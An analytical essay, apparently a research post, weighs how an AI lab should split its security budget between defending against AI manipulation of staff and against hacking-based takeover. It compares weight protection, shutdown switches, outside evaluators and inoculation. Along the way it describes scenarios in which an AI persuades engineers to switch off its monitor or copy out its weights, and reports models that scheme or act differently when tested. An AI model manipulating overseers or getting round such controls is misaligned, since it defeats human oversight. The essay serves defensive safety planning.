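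Treating staff as gullible also does harm. Managers might restrict what engineers can read or discuss, and dismiss an engineer's objection by claiming that an AI had planted it. She couldn't easily prove otherwise and might stop objecting. That matters because in both Asch's and Milgram's experiments, a few dissenters did a great deal to help others resist. A misaligned AI could also exploit the fear of manipulation by suggesting that its most persistent critic had been manipulated.

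A laboratory that distrusts people's judgement may also hand more decisions to machines. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people lose the skills needed for oversight when they stop using them, so they are least prepared when a machine fails and they have to step in. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that if AI helps to build the monitors and evaluators that oversee AI, oversight itself becomes something an AI can attack and is no longer an independent safeguard. A precaution against manipulation could therefore make a takeover easier, because an AI would have fewer people to persuade.

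### Is underestimating clearly worse?

Many people would say underestimating is worse, because a takeover is irreversible and a wasted budget is not. An article in Lawfare on AI regulation similarly favours choosing the option with the least bad worst case when a technology poses a real but uncertain risk of catastrophe. It calls AI a prime example of such a technology.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong rule that governments should regulate any possible threat to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the rule gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to be safe may burn more coal. He thinks the rule seems to work only because people look at some dangers and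 overlook others.

This seriously weakens the claim that underestimating manipulability is clearly worse. With a fixed budget, takeover is the worst outcome of both errors, since underestimating makes a persuasion-led takeover more likely and overestimating makes a hard-power takeover more likely. The irreversibility of takeover is a reason to spend more on preventing it, but not a reason to favour one kind of defence over the other.

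Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks that when nobody can assign probabilities, whether it is reasonable to plan for the worst case depends heavily on how bad that case is compared with other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by guarding against it. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought such planning made most sense when people care little about what they give up. A planner who chooses B gives up protection against hacking, which she should care about very much. A short warning about AI persuasion meets Rawls's condition much more easily.

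Fear of manipulation could also become unfalsifiable. If successful manipulation leaves no trace, finding no trace is never evidence against it, and the same argument could justify any amount of spending. Someone could even claim that anyone who disagrees is already under an AI's influence.

However, researchers can sometimes detect influence that its victims don't notice. The people using the biased writing assistants were mostly unaware of the effect on them, but the researchers could measure it by comparing groups. Anyone who wants a large budget for persuasion defences should therefore be able to name a result that would make them ask for less. Sunstein accepts milder forms of precaution and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling people about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify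 controls.

### When the balance changes

In the choice between plans A and B, fairly small changes can remove the asymmetry or reverse it:

- Suppose plan B also does other harm, such as wasting good advice and discouraging dissent, and the planner considers this as bad as 2.5 points of takeover risk. Both regrets become 7.5 points, and the threshold for switching to B rises from a third to a half.
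- Suppose better hacking adds 1 point to plan A's risk and 6 points to plan B's, whether or not people are easily manipulated. The regrets swap places, at 5 for A and 10 for B, and the planner should switch only if she is more than two-thirds sure that people are easily manipulated.
- Suppose a new donor pays for the persuasion defences, so that the hard-power budget stays the same. Overestimating then wastes money but doesn't weaken the other defences, and a strong lean towards caution is much easier to defend, unless the donor would have funded hard-power defences instead.

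AI's rapid progress in hacking during 2026 makes the second change a realistic concern, and weakens the case for moving a laboratory's security budget from defenses against hard power to defenses against persuasion just as a precaution.

How much worse one error is than the other also depends on the precaution. If missing a threat would do 19 times as much harm as a needless warning, the laboratory should plan its warnings for the 95th percentile of manipulability. If taking a decision away from experienced engineers would do two-thirds as much harm as leaving it with engineers whom an AI can manipulate, planning for the 60th percentile is enough. Underestimating is most clearly the worse mistake when one person's approval can't be undone and an extra check takes little effort, as when an AI asks to copy its own weights. This is much less clear when the precaution would take staff away from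 protecting the servers that hold those weights.

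## What is it worth to measure manipulability first?

Before choosing between plans A, B and C, the planner could pay for research into how manipulable people are. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) shows how to put a price on such research. Its example is a construction company that could pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid for a government contract. The spy's report is worth the extra profit the company expects from changing its own bid after reading it, so it is worth nothing if the company wouldn't change its bid.

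A study of manipulability is worth something only if at least one possible result would change the plan. High stakes don't guarantee this. When analysts valued detailed surveys of vulnerable sites for the US Department of Homeland Security, the worst disaster they considered would have cost $6 billion, but the most valuable survey was worth only $1.1 million. For some sites, the department already knew that it should pay for protection, and for others it knew that it shouldn't.

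### Perfect knowledge and imperfect tests

In the earlier example, plan A (hard-power defences) leaves a risk of 4% if people are resistant and 20% if they are easily manipulated, plan B (persuasion defences) 9% and 10%, and plan C (shared defences) 6% and 12%. At a 30% chance that people are easily manipulated, the planner chooses C, with an expected risk of 7.8%. If she knew the truth, she would choose A for resistant people and B for easily manipulated ones:

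expected risk with perfect knowledge = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 7.8 − 5.8 = 2.0 points of risk.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever is true. It reports "resistant" with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The chance that people are easily manipulated is then 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 10%, and A is the best plan. If the test reports "easily manipulated", the chance is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%, and B is slightly better than C. So she follows the test:

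expected risk = (0.56 × 4 + 0.06 × 20) + (0.14 × 9 + 0.24 × 10) = 3.44 + 3.66 = 7.1

This test is worth 0.7 points. A test that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because it would move her estimate from 30% to either 22% or 39%, and Plan C is best anywhere between 20% and 60%.

| How often the test is right | Plan if it reports "resistant" | Plan if it reports "easily manipulated" | Expected risk | Value in points |
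|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | C | C | 7.80% | 0 |
| 70% | A | C | 7.54% | 0.26 |
| 80% | A | B | 7.10% | 0.70 |
| 90% | A | B | 6.45% | 1.35 |
| 100% | A | B | 5.80% | 2.00 |

Nearly all the value of the 80% test (0.64 of the 0.70 points) comes from the chance of a "resistant" result, which would let the planner concentrate on hard power. The other result adds little because B is barely better than C at 63%. With these numbers, a study that could only show that people are easy to manipulate would hardly be worth running.

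The planner can judge a proposed study by asking how likely each result would be if people are resistant to manipulation and how likely if they are easily manipulated. To move her from C to A, a result has to be at least 1.7 times as likely if people are resistant as if they are easily manipulated. To move her from C to B, it has to be at least 3.5 times as likely if they are easily manipulated as if they are resistant.

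The test's value also depends on her starting belief. Someone who sees only a 5% chance that people are easily manipulated would choose plan A and stick to it after either result of the 80% test. The sceptic at 10% and the colleague at 70% from the earlier example would both gain from the test, because an unwelcome result would move either to plan C.

Measuring manipulability first is worth less when the planner can split her budget. The laboratory with ten security posts, for example, faces a persuasion risk of 11% if people are easily manipulated and 1% if they are resistant. Without a study, its best split is seven posts on hard power and three on persuasion, which leaves a total risk of 3.29%. If it gave up one post to fund a perfect study and then divided the other nine optimally, the risk would be 3.23%. That is only 0.06 percentage points lower, and an imperfect study could easily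 leave the laboratory worse off. But every laboratory can use the same result, so a government or foundation may find the study well worth funding even if it isn't worth a post to any one laboratory.

### Studies that could change a plan

Most experiments on AI persuasion would do badly by this standard if the worry is that an AI could manipulate an insider. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typical conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns. An AI could probably shift opinions about public policy in nine minutes whether or not it could get an engineer to switch off a monitor, so finding such a shift should barely change the planner's estimate of how manipulable insiders are.

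Studies of longer contact are closer to what she needs to know, but even a long study can include few conversations about the subject being tested. Velez and colleagues instructed their covert chatbot to bring up universal basic income only when a conversation offered a natural opening. After five weeks, only a third of the participants it was meant to persuade had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the eight weeks. Even then, participants averaged only two or three such conversations over the whole study.

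Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open argument. Even if that whole effect came from the 60% of people who saw the subject mentioned, their opinions moved by only about 0.057, less than a sixth as much as with the open argument. But in a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it. This moved opinion by 0.168, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion seems to work much better when the subject comes up anyway, and requests for access come up every day in a laboratory.

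A more useful study would give people an AI colleague for months and then have it ask for something they should refuse, such as permission to skip a safety check. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* offers a partial model. Different participants used AIs that sought a relationship more or less strongly, and 89% of participants completed the four weeks. If people refused the request as often after six months with a friendly AI as on the first day, that would be real evidence that they resist manipulation.

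The request should also require some personal sacrifice, and the setting should resemble the one that worries the planner. Akbulut and colleagues tested an AI on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and found that it was highly effective on investments, less so on public policy and least effective on health. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The investment result didn't carry over to health questions such as food supplements, so a planner can't assume that it carries over to the security of model weights.

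Researchers also need human subjects, because counting how often an AI tries to manipulate doesn't show how well it succeeds. In the conversations about public policy, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of the AI's messages containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but researchers detected no difference in what participants then believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

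The best subjects would be the people who hold the access. A laboratory could run drills in which an AI asks staff to approve something improper, much as companies send their own employees fake phishing emails. A few approvals would reveal a weakness, but showing that staff are resistant is much harder. If all 200 employees refused, the true approval rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and even the 1% in the earlier example was dangerously high. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive refusals. The laboratory could get that many by repeating the drill 15 times, but staff would soon learn to recognise it.

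The planner should also want to know how people behave after easy precautions, since she would presumably take those anyway. The short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested halved the effect of AI persuasion, and also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)*, participants played the part of a language model in training, which lowered their odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of them would otherwise have been persuaded, about 37% still would be. The 42% reduction was only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

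Orchinik and Rand warned participants just before the conversation, but an engineer might be warned when she is hired and receive the dangerous request two years later. A study that followed people for even six months after a warning could change a laboratory's plan. If the protection lasted, the laboratory could spend much less on other defences against persuasion.

### Simulated people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as the targets. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models at reversing the opinion of a "voter" played by another language model. The models' success rates ranged from 82% to 99%. The report summarizes an older experiment on people but includes no new one.

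That older experiment, reported in the first edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2025)*, tested the same nine topics on 8,913 people and on OpenAI's o4-mini. The AIs persuaded the people 51% of the time on average, and they persuaded o4-mini 76% of the time.

| AI persuader | Success with o4-mini | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 43.5% |
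| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.0% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.6% | 57.4% |

These are the models that scored above 80% with o4-mini and that the researchers also tested on people. Their success rates with people ranged from 44% to 63%, so a score above 80% against a simulated voter is weak evidence of how often an AI would persuade a person. These scores also don't reliably rank the persuaders. GPT-4o was the second best of all the models at persuading o4-mini but the second worst at persuading people.

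A move of only one point on a ten-point scale also counted as a "success", and with some models more than a quarter of people moved the other way, so many of the successes may have been ordinary wavering. The first edition itself concludes that language models "cannot serve as direct simulators" of how susceptible people are.

A simulated person's gullibility also depends on how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train a small model to resist persuasion, and cut the average shift in its opinions by 62%. If a developer can change a simulation's result that much without any change in people, a planner can't treat the result as a measurement of people.

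Simulations of real people do better when they start from each person's original opinion. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, recorded how 391 British adults changed their opinions after reading Reddit comments, then had six models imitate each of them. When the models were given a person's original opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias. Without it they failed, and adding details of age or personality didn't reliably help.

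Even the better simulations got the pattern of opinion change wrong. The real people usually kept their opinion and occasionally changed it a lot, whereas the simulated people changed theirs often and by a little. A laboratory can't ignore that error, because the rare person who changes their mind completely is the one who might give an AI access it shouldn't have.

Simulated people also walk away less often than real people do. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) took 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and had a model write the customer's next reply at various points. The model was very good at imitating customers who eventually paid. But among customers who didn't pay, 25% of real replies showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still considering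 the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. Telling the model that it was free to lose interest hardly helped, because it then made the wrong customers lose interest.

Both errors make people look easier to manipulate than they are, at least in a sales chat or a debate. A planner who relied on simulations would therefore tend to spend too much on defences against persuasion. She could try to correct for this, but the correction varies by model, from 28 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 46 for GPT-4o, and nobody would know the right correction for a new model without testing it on people.

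One proposal from people who work on cognitive security combines simulations with large studies of human volunteers. The simulations would show how an AI behaves towards different kinds of people over a short period, and would let evaluators compare many models under identical conditions. The human studies would establish how well the simulations match reality, and would measure long-term effects, which the simulations would not cover. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the human studies more important than the simulations. Simulated users can also change how the AI behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in their AI's conversations with simulated participants than in those with real ones.

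### Consent, old models and half-hearted attempts

Researchers normally have to tell people that they are in an experiment, which may make them more wary. The AI also has to comply, so Jones and colleagues told theirs that participants had signed a waiver accepting that it might lie, that they would learn the correct answers afterwards and that they would suffer no other harm. This is a reasonable way to test what an AI can do, but it doesn't show what the AI would do unprompted to someone who had not consented. The Zurich researchers who ran an experiment on Reddit avoided these problems by not asking for consent, but few universities will want to repeat that.

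There are more acceptable ways to get realistic results. Staff could agree, when hired, to occasional unannounced drills. Researchers could also avoid manipulating anyone by taking influence away instead of adding it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* measured what changed when a random group of users was paid to stop using Facebook. Researchers could similarly pay some engineers to work without their AI assistant for a few months, then compare how carefully these engineers and their colleagues check its requests.

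Persuasion studies also tend to describe models that companies have already replaced, though the delay can be short. Velez and colleagues enrolled their first participants in June 2026 and published in November. A two-year study of trust in an AI colleague would take longer, but parts of it would stay useful because some human behavior probably changes more slowly than the models do, such as how much people relax after a year without incident or how often they consult a colleague about an odd request.

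A more serious problem is that a study may not show how persuasive an AI can be. Linch writes that researchers find it hard to bring out an AI's full persuasive ability, for practical and ethical reasons. If an AI fails to persuade people, those people may be resistant, or the researchers may have given the AI poor instructions and too little time.

Underperformance by the AI makes a report of "resistant" less reliable, and that is the result worth most to the planner. Suppose the 80% test is still right 80% of the time if people are resistant, but only 60% of the time if they are easily manipulated, because the AI often underperforms. A report of "resistant" would then leave an 18% chance that people are easily manipulated. That is only just low enough to justify plan A, and the value of the test falls from 0.70 points to 0.16. Spending money on getting the AI to try harder may therefore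 do more good than spending it on more participants.

### Could the tests train better manipulators?

Any reliable measure of how well an AI manipulates people can also serve as a training target, because a developer could reward the AI for scoring high instead of low. The better a simulation matches real people, the more useful it is for practice, and an AI can practice on simulated people repeatedly without tiring them or being reported to the police. Akbulut and colleagues, who want others to adopt their methods, have published detailed testing protocols and aim to release their data.

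The researcher who proposed combining simulations with human studies accepts that this is a real drawback, but thinks it is small. The simulations need only be lifelike enough to bring out an AI's short-term behaviour. An unscrupulous company that wanted to optimise for short-term reactions could already experiment on its own users, so a simulation would help it little. Independent evaluators would gain much more because they have no such pool of users.

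This answer is good for large companies but less convincing for anyone without users to practise on, such as a small propaganda outfit or a misaligned AI inside a laboratory. A good simulation would help them for the same reason it helps evaluators. The studies that planners need most are also the most dangerous. For example, a record of which approaches worked on security engineers after six months of contact would be close to a manual for carrying out the laboratory story.

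Evaluators can limit the risk by publishing how often people gave way but not the conversations that persuaded them, and by keeping the best simulations on secure computers. They should also keep the records away from the AI systems under test, which might otherwise learn from them. This secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to check the results. That drawback is easily worth accepting for drills on a laboratory's own staff, but probably not for a short chat about taxation, since advertisers and campaigns already know most of what such a study would reveal.

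### Waiting for the results

If leaving the laboratory undefended during the study added one percentage point to the risk of takeover, the 80% test would do more harm than good. Delay also leaves less time to use the answer. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, a five-year study can help reduce only the risk in the last five, so it is worth half as much as a study that gives the same answer immediately.

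But she can start on Plan C while the study runs, since it is already her best choice at 30%, and move to A or B if the results justify it. This works as long as she can redirect the money later and the study doesn't tie up the few people who would build the defences. She should write down beforehand which results would make her switch, because it is easy to explain away an inconvenient one afterwards.

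Measuring manipulability first conflicts with building defences when a specialised defence takes years to build or can't be undone. Suppose the laboratory has to decide this year whether to order a custom-built secure data centre, which would use up most of its budget. If a good study will report within six months, waiting probably makes sense. If the first useful results are three years away, the laboratory has to decide on what it knows now rather than wait for them.

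Some measurements can't be put off either. A study of how long-term reliance on AI affects people's judgement needs a comparison group who don't rely on it, and in a few years it may be hard to find engineers willing to work without it.

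## Which defences help whether or not people are easily manipulated?

A laboratory that can't wait for better evidence can look for no-regret defences, meaning measures worth taking whether people prove easy or hard to manipulate. The idea comes from climate policy, where people have argued since the 1990s about whether no-regret measures exist.

### What counts as no-regret

The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, strictly defined a no-regrets option in its Third Assessment Report as one that cuts greenhouse gas emissions and whose benefits exceed its cost, even without counting the climate damage it prevents. Insulating a house qualifies if it saves more on heating than the insulation costs.

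People who write about adapting to climate change use the term more loosely. Preston, Mustelin and Maloney write in *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide* that some mean any measure with side benefits, but that the more common meaning is probably a measure that brings a net benefit however the climate changes. The definition used here is closest to the second. Under the IPCC's definition, a defence would have to bring a net benefit even if no AI ever attempted a takeover. A few defences might meet that standard. For example, securing model weights also protects them from competitors and foreign spies.

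Three tests help to pick out good candidates:

- Does the measure reduce the risk of both persuasion-led and hard-power takeovers?
- Does it work without relying on the judgement of someone the AI is influencing?
- Is it worth its cost if people prove resistant to manipulation?

The cost test uses the case where people are resistant to manipulation because that is usually the harder one to pass. Suppose the laboratory with seven security posts on hard power and three on persuasion moves one of the seven to a shared measure. This adds 0.53 percentage points of hard-power risk, which the shared measure must offset. With the earlier invented figures, the total risk after the move is 2.56% if people are resistant, so the measure must cut it by at least 21%. If people are easily manipulated, the total is 6.78%, and a cut of 8% is enough.

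### Changing and inspecting the model

Training a model to be less inclined to seek power or deceive would help against takeover by either manipulation or hard power, however easily staff could be manipulated. It is also likely to be worth its cost, because developers already train their models and customers want honest ones. However, it is hard to tell whether such training has worked.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. The work showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or overseen, and that as training by reward continues, they can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users tell them to do. Training could therefore produce a model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded. The same doubt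 applies to the good results of newer Anthropic models in AISI's simulated challenges.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises another problem with training AIs to be truthful. If an AI is already trying to convince a politician of something false, its safety training has presumably failed, and there is no clear reason to expect extra truthfulness training to succeed.

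Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, partly in the hope of detecting lies and hidden aims without relying on what the model says. A persuasive answer would not fool a detector that ignores the answer. But if lies are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector flags 99% of lies and 1% of honest statements. In 10,000 statements, it would flag about 10 lies and 100 honest statements, so about 10 in every 11 alarms would be false.

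Someone then has to investigate the alarms, and if she asks the AI to explain them, she is back to judging a persuasive explanation. The laboratory could avoid this by automatically pausing the AI's task at each alarm, but it would lose a lot of work to the many false alarms. Inspection is promising against both kinds of takeover, but it won't be a no-regret defence until detectors make far fewer mistakes.

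### Protecting the weights

In the laboratory story, the AI gets its weights out with the researchers' permission, and in a hard-power takeover it might steal them. A limit on how much data can leave the building would slow both. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes at least 100 days, which gives the laboratory time to notice.

Limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold an AI's weights works however persuasive the AI is, provided that nobody can easily lift the limit. A slow cable is therefore safer than a software setting that one engineer can change, because the AI could get around the setting by persuading that engineer. Strict protection of the weights is expensive because researchers use them every day, but it also stops human thieves, so much of the money would be well spent even if people proved resistant to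 manipulation.

However, an AI may not need to leave the company's systems, and locking down its weights would not stop it from causing harm within them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

### Being able to stop the AI

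A laboratory that can cut off an AI's computers, network access and passwords within minutes could interrupt a takeover by either manipulation or hard power, as long as no copy has escaped. It needs to practise, because a drill might reveal that the shutdown procedure misses some copies, or that staff can no longer do essential work without the AI. An untested procedure could also make managers confident enough to give the AI more access than they otherwise would.

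The switch's weak point is that someone has to decide to use it. An AI that has been useful for a year can give good reasons to delay, and some of them may be true. Stopping the AI by default reduces this problem. For example, the system could shut the AI down whenever its monitor stops reporting, so that switching off the monitor, as the researchers do in the laboratory story, would also stop the AI. The AI would then have to persuade someone to restart it, and how hard that is depends on the approval rules.

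Whether this defence is worth using depends mainly on how much damage an unnecessary stop would do. If the AI is doing routine research, being able to stop it is worth occasionally losing an afternoon's work. If it is running a hospital or a power grid, an unnecessary stop could do serious harm, and a controlled slowdown or a switch to a simpler system would be safer.

### Independent evaluators

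Outside evaluators can check a company's claims about its models and safeguards. Until recently, they often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the one behind the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every copy in use.

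Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the evaluator METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Syzov (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, an article in Ukrainian. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions, only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

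The right to publish makes this a better defence against manipulation than a private review. If an AI won over Anthropic's leaders, they could not suppress METR's conclusions, but they could still withhold much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than Syzov describes. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

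Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would be barred from auditing the company.

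Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff and use the same AI tools also risk coming to trust the same AI for the same reasons. They would be a stronger check if they did their main analysis with tools from another source.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and it can publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating).

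In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

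These limits matter more for manipulation than for hacking. In the laboratory story, the clearest warning sign is an informal group of staff who argue for giving the AI more freedom. An evaluator who can test the model but can't read messages or talk freely to employees would probably miss it. OpenAI's programme is therefore better suited to finding out what its models might do than whether one has already won over its staff.

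### Incident reporting

When a company reports that an AI nearly caused serious harm, others can check for the same weakness. One reporting system can cover both hacking and manipulation, as both were covered in AISI's report on its July 2026 test. Reporting can be inexpensive, though it takes staff time and may embarrass the company. Syzov writes that from late August to mid-October, a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two, and that these cases strengthened calls for independent checks on AI companies.

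Reporting works less well against manipulation, because people can't report influence they haven't noticed. Companies could reduce this problem by automatically recording certain events, such as every time an AI gains wider access, whether or not anyone finds them suspicious.

### Patching and biosecurity

Some defences work almost entirely against hard power. Software patching fixes flaws that an AI could use to break into a network, but it doesn't stop an engineer from willingly giving the AI access. It might also lead an AI that would otherwise have hacked the network to try persuasion instead. Biosecurity measures, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, could stop an AI from building or using a biological weapon, but not from persuading a minister to hand over control.

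Patching and biosecurity can both still be good value if people are resistant to manipulation. Criminals exploit software flaws anyway, and protective equipment helps in natural pandemics. They may even meet the IPCC's strict definition by paying for themselves without counting any reduction in takeover risk. A planner who insists on measures that help against both kinds of takeover could therefore reject some of the best available measures.

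### How long inoculation lasts

Inoculation works only against manipulation. It warns people about misleading tactics and shows them weakened examples so that they learn to recognise those tactics. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested how long the protection lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). Some participants also had a booster session after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

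| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate misinformation | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six misleading techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | not given | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

An effect of 0.74 means a typical person who read the text resisted the misinformation better than about 77% of people who hadn't. After 29 days, that figure had fallen to 61%. If the effect kept shrinking at the rate seen between the second and fifth weeks, it would be almost zero (about 0.03) after six months. The video's effect was weaker at first but seemed to fade more slowly, though according to the paper's discussion, the effects of videos stopped being statistically significant within two weeks without a booster.

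The best booster for the video reminded people how to spot the trick, while one that only reminded them of the threat did little. In general, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. A laboratory that wants lasting protection should therefore repeat short, practical lessons rather than try to frighten its staff once a year.

Other research also finds that the protection fades quickly. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites an earlier trial whose effect fell from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports more lasting effects, which persist for at least a week, and for three months or more with brief reminders. But according to *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing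 Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, most trials have not tracked how the protection declines, and most took place online in Western countries.

It is also unclear whether inoculation works against an AI that argues back. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from static material such as posts and headlines, whereas an AI can mix manipulation with real help in the same conversation. Recognising manipulation may not be enough to resist it. In five studies with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation made participants better at identifying it, but they got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

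The short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested is more encouraging because it worked in real conversations with an AI, but nobody knows how long the protection lasts. Averaged across both experiments, the warning reduced the shift in opinion by only about two points on a 100-point scale. Showing it again just before an engineer approves a risky request might help, though *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people tended to disregard warnings that interrupted a task.

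### How the candidates compare

The table applies the three tests to each candidate defence. The answers are rough judgements, and a particular version of a defence could do better or worse.

| Defence | Helps against both kinds of takeover? | Works without good judgement from someone under influence? | Worth its cost if people are resistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against power-seeking and deception | yes | yes, if it really works | yes |
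| Inspecting a model's internal workings | yes | partly, since someone must interpret the alarms | not until false alarms are rarer |
| Protecting model weights | yes, unless the AI can win from inside | yes, if nobody can easily lift the limits | yes |
| Independent evaluation with publication rights | yes, if evaluators can also talk to staff | partly, since evaluators can be misled too | yes |
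| Incident reporting | yes, but less for manipulation | only for automatic reports | yes |
| Tested ability to slow or stop AI | yes, until a copy escapes | only if it stops by default | yes, if false stops are rare or harmless |
| Software patching | no, mainly hard power | yes | yes |
| Biosecurity | no, only hard power | yes | yes |
| Inoculation | no, only manipulation | no | a short warning is, but repeated courses may not be |

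Protecting the weights comes closest to passing all three tests today. Training would be better if anyone could verify that it had worked. Evaluation and incident reporting are worth having mostly because they take few resources and can show where the other defences are failing, but they can't stop a takeover unless somebody acts on the findings.

### What the label can hide

Few measures are free. The IPCC noted that most studies of no-regrets options had left out some of the costs of implementing them or their side effects on others. A cost estimate for protecting model weights might likewise include the hardware but not the months of slower research. Preston and colleagues find it difficult to think of any measure that involves no regret, because the money could always have been spent on something else and not everyone will agree that the measure is appropriate. Of the 108 documents they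 found that used this kind of language about climate adaptation, 71 endorsed the idea and only three criticised it.

Calling a measure "no-regret" can also lead planners to overlook the resources it diverts from specialised defences. In the earlier example, Plan C, the shared defences, was no longer the best choice under any probabilities once it became two points worse, and a planner reassured by the label could miss such a change. Preston and colleagues warn of "single action bias", in which people lose interest in a problem after doing one thing about it. A laboratory's managers might feel that they have dealt with manipulation because they have hired evaluators, even if those evaluators never speak to staff.

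Some supposedly safe measures do harm. Lisa Dilling and colleagues showed that short-term "no regrets" adaptation to climate change can make people more vulnerable, according to CIRES (2015), a research institute in Colorado. Protecting model weights could also do harm if the laboratory gave a few trusted engineers sole control over them, because those engineers would then be obvious targets for an AI to manipulate.

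A more serious objection is that several of these measures end with a decision by the same person. Suppose a laboratory has three defences, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if a security director has to act on every alarm, and an AI has a 5% chance of persuading her to ignore them all, the chance of total failure rises to about 5.1%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

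That is about 50 times higher, and adding a fourth defence that also reports to her would barely reduce it. Automatic stops and evaluators who can publish without her permission would help much more, because they would still work if she were wrong.

### When specialised defences should come first

Defences that help against both manipulation and hard power may rely on more specialised ones, such as server security. An AI that can break into the laboratory's servers might disable the stop switch, alter the incident logs and remove the limit on outgoing data. OpenAI's latest models can already break into AISI's hardest test network, so a laboratory with known security flaws should fix those that expose its safeguards before it spends much on anything else.

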